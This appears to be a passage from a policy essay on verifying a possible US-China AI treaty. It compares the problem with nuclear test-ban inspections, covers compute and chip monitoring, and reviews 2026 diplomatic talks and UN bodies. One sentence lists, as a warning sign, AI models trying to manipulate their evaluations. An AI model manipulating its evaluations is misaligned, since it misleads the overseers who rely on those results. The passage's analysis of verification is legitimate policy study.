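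### Inspection, secrecy and the 1963 test ban

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that rivals seldom limit their weapons, even though both would save money, because the access a state needs to check its rival's compliance can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. A deal is possible only if each side can be reassured by monitoring that the other can safely allow. They find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

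The talks on a nuclear test ban are an unusually clear example. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. Each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert. The Soviet Union also saw every inspection as a chance for the United States to spy.

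The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so compromising on five inspections might not have produced a treaty. They settled that summer for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could monitor from outside the other's territory. Underground tests, which couldn't be monitored without inspectors, remained legal.

Technology later removed much of the original difficulty of detecting nuclear tests. The monitoring network built for the 1996 test-ban treaty detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The treaty has still not entered into force, so better detection was not enough to bring in the remaining states.

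Under an AI agreement, an inspector might learn what a military uses its models for, or how a company trains its models, which is worth billions of dollars to a competitor. An enemy could also use a list of the largest data centers to choose targets. The Soviet government feared in 1946 that inspectors would identify targets in this way.

### What monitors could learn about a training run

Daley examines a deliberately demanding case, in which the United States and China forbid any training run above a certain amount of computation on specified chips unless they have declared it in advance. National laws require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that are hard to alter. A jointly governed secretariat compares these records with chip inventories and other evidence, and can ask for controlled access to a site if it finds discrepancies. The two countries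 also agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences will be.

Much of this looks feasible for large sites. The biggest AI data centers use as much electricity as a city, so satellites and power records can help locate them. Manufacturers and customs records can help inspectors count chips. The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later check whether the snapshots match the developer's account of the run. Daley also describes hardware that could use cryptography to prove how much computation it had done without disclosing the training process.

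Other things would be much harder to verify:

- Chips that nobody declared. Mahmood writes that most of China's computing power comes from smuggled American chips and from American chips that Chinese users rent remotely. If so, an inventory would begin with large gaps, and China would have to admit to the smuggling in order to fill them.
- A run that a developer divides among many small sites.
- Improvements in method, which researchers can make on few chips and carry in their heads.
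- What somebody does with a finished model, including further training for military use.

A treaty could use warning signs other than computing power. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests several, such as how much AI research AI systems do on their own and whether models try to manipulate their evaluations. These signs relate more directly to the danger than a count of operations does. But outsiders could not observe them through satellites or chip logs, so they would need access to the laboratory, where secret work is kept.

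### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that with AI, better monitoring may not ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy, because an improvement in one part of verification can make another part worse. More access gives more assurance but exposes more secrets. If the parties restrict access to protect those secrets, they leave more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access. Better AI analysis helps inspectors detect violations, but it also helps them infer other things from the same records.

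For example, in 1963 Washington asked for seven inspections and Moscow would allow three. Suppose better instruments had reassured Washington enough to ask for only six, but had also let each visiting team learn three times as much about Soviet bases. If Moscow had then allowed only one visit, the gap would have grown from four to five.

Daley's argument shows how this can happen, but not that it usually would. A method that proved one fact and revealed nothing else would avoid the problem, which is why the cryptographic proposals are important. They still require each government to trust the hardware. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the American chip designer Nvidia over suspected security risks in a chip it sold in China, so Beijing may be reluctant to rely on American chips for verification.

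### How the comparison changes if inspection fails

As long as dangerous models require enormous data centers, a limit on training would resemble the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material. It would also resemble the rule on tankers' ballast tanks, because violating either would take large equipment and the cooperation of several companies. The IAEA and tanker arrangements have worked tolerably well for declared material and visible equipment.

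If a state could train a dangerous model on a cluster small enough for inspectors to miss easily, the closest case would be the Biological Weapons Convention. Falling computing requirements could make this the closest comparison within a few years, even if nobody cheated and the inspectors did their jobs. Negotiators would have to decide early whether to keep lowering the computing threshold for inspection, which would bring more ordinary businesses under inspection each time.

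Inspection would matter much less if the leading state expected a lasting monopoly. Daley assumes that each side wants warning of the other's progress, but concedes that a leader who expected a decisive advantage would have little reason to give that warning. The Baruch Plan failed in circumstances closer to the second case.

### Do Washington and Beijing want the same thing?

Some skeptics, including Lewis, doubt there is enough common interest for an agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips that week, including chips in data centers abroad.

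According to Mahmood, some American policymakers want to extend America's AI lead over China to as much as two years before they negotiate. They expect China to accept a deal then, for fear of a worse one later. The Baruch Plan is a reason to doubt this, because the American nuclear monopoly led Stalin to speed up work on a Soviet bomb instead of settling. China can already buy few advanced American chips, and Bessent himself said it was ordering few of the ones it could buy while it tried to build its own.

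The two governments do share at least some interest, however. Mahmood reports that China's spy chief has warned that AI threatens the Communist Party's rule, and Wagman argues that neither country benefits from losing control of its own systems. Both may want to avoid losing control but disagree about how much to slow AI development to prevent it.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress toward global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. The historical record partly supports this. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and governments adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. But COVID-19 killed millions of people, and states have still not finished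 the Pandemic Agreement. A crisis seems to help most when the remedy places little burden on states and someone has already worked it out. The crisis might also be the event that the agreement was meant to prevent.

Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, would rather not wait and proposes a narrow pact between the United States and China that leaves aside privacy, censorship and the values that AI should serve. The two governments would agree on warning signs and slow or pause specified kinds of development when progress toward a dangerous capability outran the safeguards. Wagman considers perfect verification impossible and would instead aim to make cheating detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that complying is the better choice.

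That is the right aim, but whether it is feasible depends on the size of the prize. In the calculation with T at 50, a 64 percent chance of detection would no longer deter anyone. Wagman's pact also needs someone to decide that a warning sign has appeared, and the leading company's government would have strong reason to dispute that decision. Daley's proposal for reciprocal warning requires less, since both states could continue developing AI after declaring a run. It would reduce surprises but would not directly slow either state.

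Others, including the critics Hatz discusses, object to the historical comparisons themselves because AI differs so much from nuclear technology. Daley partly agrees. Daley writes that arms control scholarship helps with questions about access and uncertainty, but that some Cold War agreements rested on each side accepting that the other could destroy it, and a race for a lasting monopoly might offer no such basis for restraint.

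Mahmood also argues that past strategic treaties between two states came either when the states were roughly equal or when the weaker one decided that it could not win the race and had better accept a disadvantage. This fits the main American-Soviet treaties well, and also the Washington Naval Treaty, in which Japan accepted only three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to Britain or the United States. The multilateral Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that weaker states will also accept unequal rules when they do not strongly want the weapon or when they rely on another state's protection. China, however, strongly wants AI and does not rely on another state's protection in that field.

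### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that they held the first of these talks in September as part of their trade negotiations.

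After President Xi's visit to Washington that month, both sides announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for AI incidents. The American statement is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which match closely except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The next AI exchange was due in November.

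The incident channel commits neither government to much. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. The WHO's far more exact rules define a reportable event and set deadlines in hours, but governments still have reasons to delay. A hotline can be useful even without such rules, because a government that fears a misunderstanding wants to be able to call.

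Bessent said in November that the dialogue would cover how each side tests advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. The dialogue contains no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). It therefore does not limit training runs or give anyone a right to inspect them.

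When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI. Bessent described this both as humans taking part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and as no major military operation beginning without a human. A drone that chose its own targets during a battle would break the first rule but might not break the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Even a clear rule would be very hard to verify, because the difference between a weapon that waits for a human and one that does not may be a few lines of software. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

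A separate American document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, proposes internal safety controls and outside audits for AI companies. Mahmood says nothing in it legally compels the signatories to act. The accord could give the United States some practice auditing its own companies, which any treaty with China would require, but it does not bind China.

### The UN panel and dialogue

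The United Nations has two new bodies on AI, both limited to non-military uses. One, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, assesses evidence and has no power to set rules. Its preliminary report, published on July 1, 2026, covers subjects from economic effects to child safety. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The panel also warned that conclusive evidence may arrive too late to use, which is a serious objection to waiting for a crisis before acting.

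Shared evidence could still make an agreement easier. In the Oslo-Seattle data on environmental regimes, conflicting interests did the most damage where the parties also understood the problem poorly. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel needs both scientific independence and political acceptance to keep its authority. If Washington or Beijing dismissed an assessment as political, it would do little to help them agree.

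The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets yearly and has no power to bind governments either. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups attended the first meeting, in Geneva on July 6 and 7 (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026). The meeting called for an inclusive and collaborative system of global governance (Zhang, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026). New co-chairs are now planning the second meeting, due to take place in New York in 2027 (Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026).
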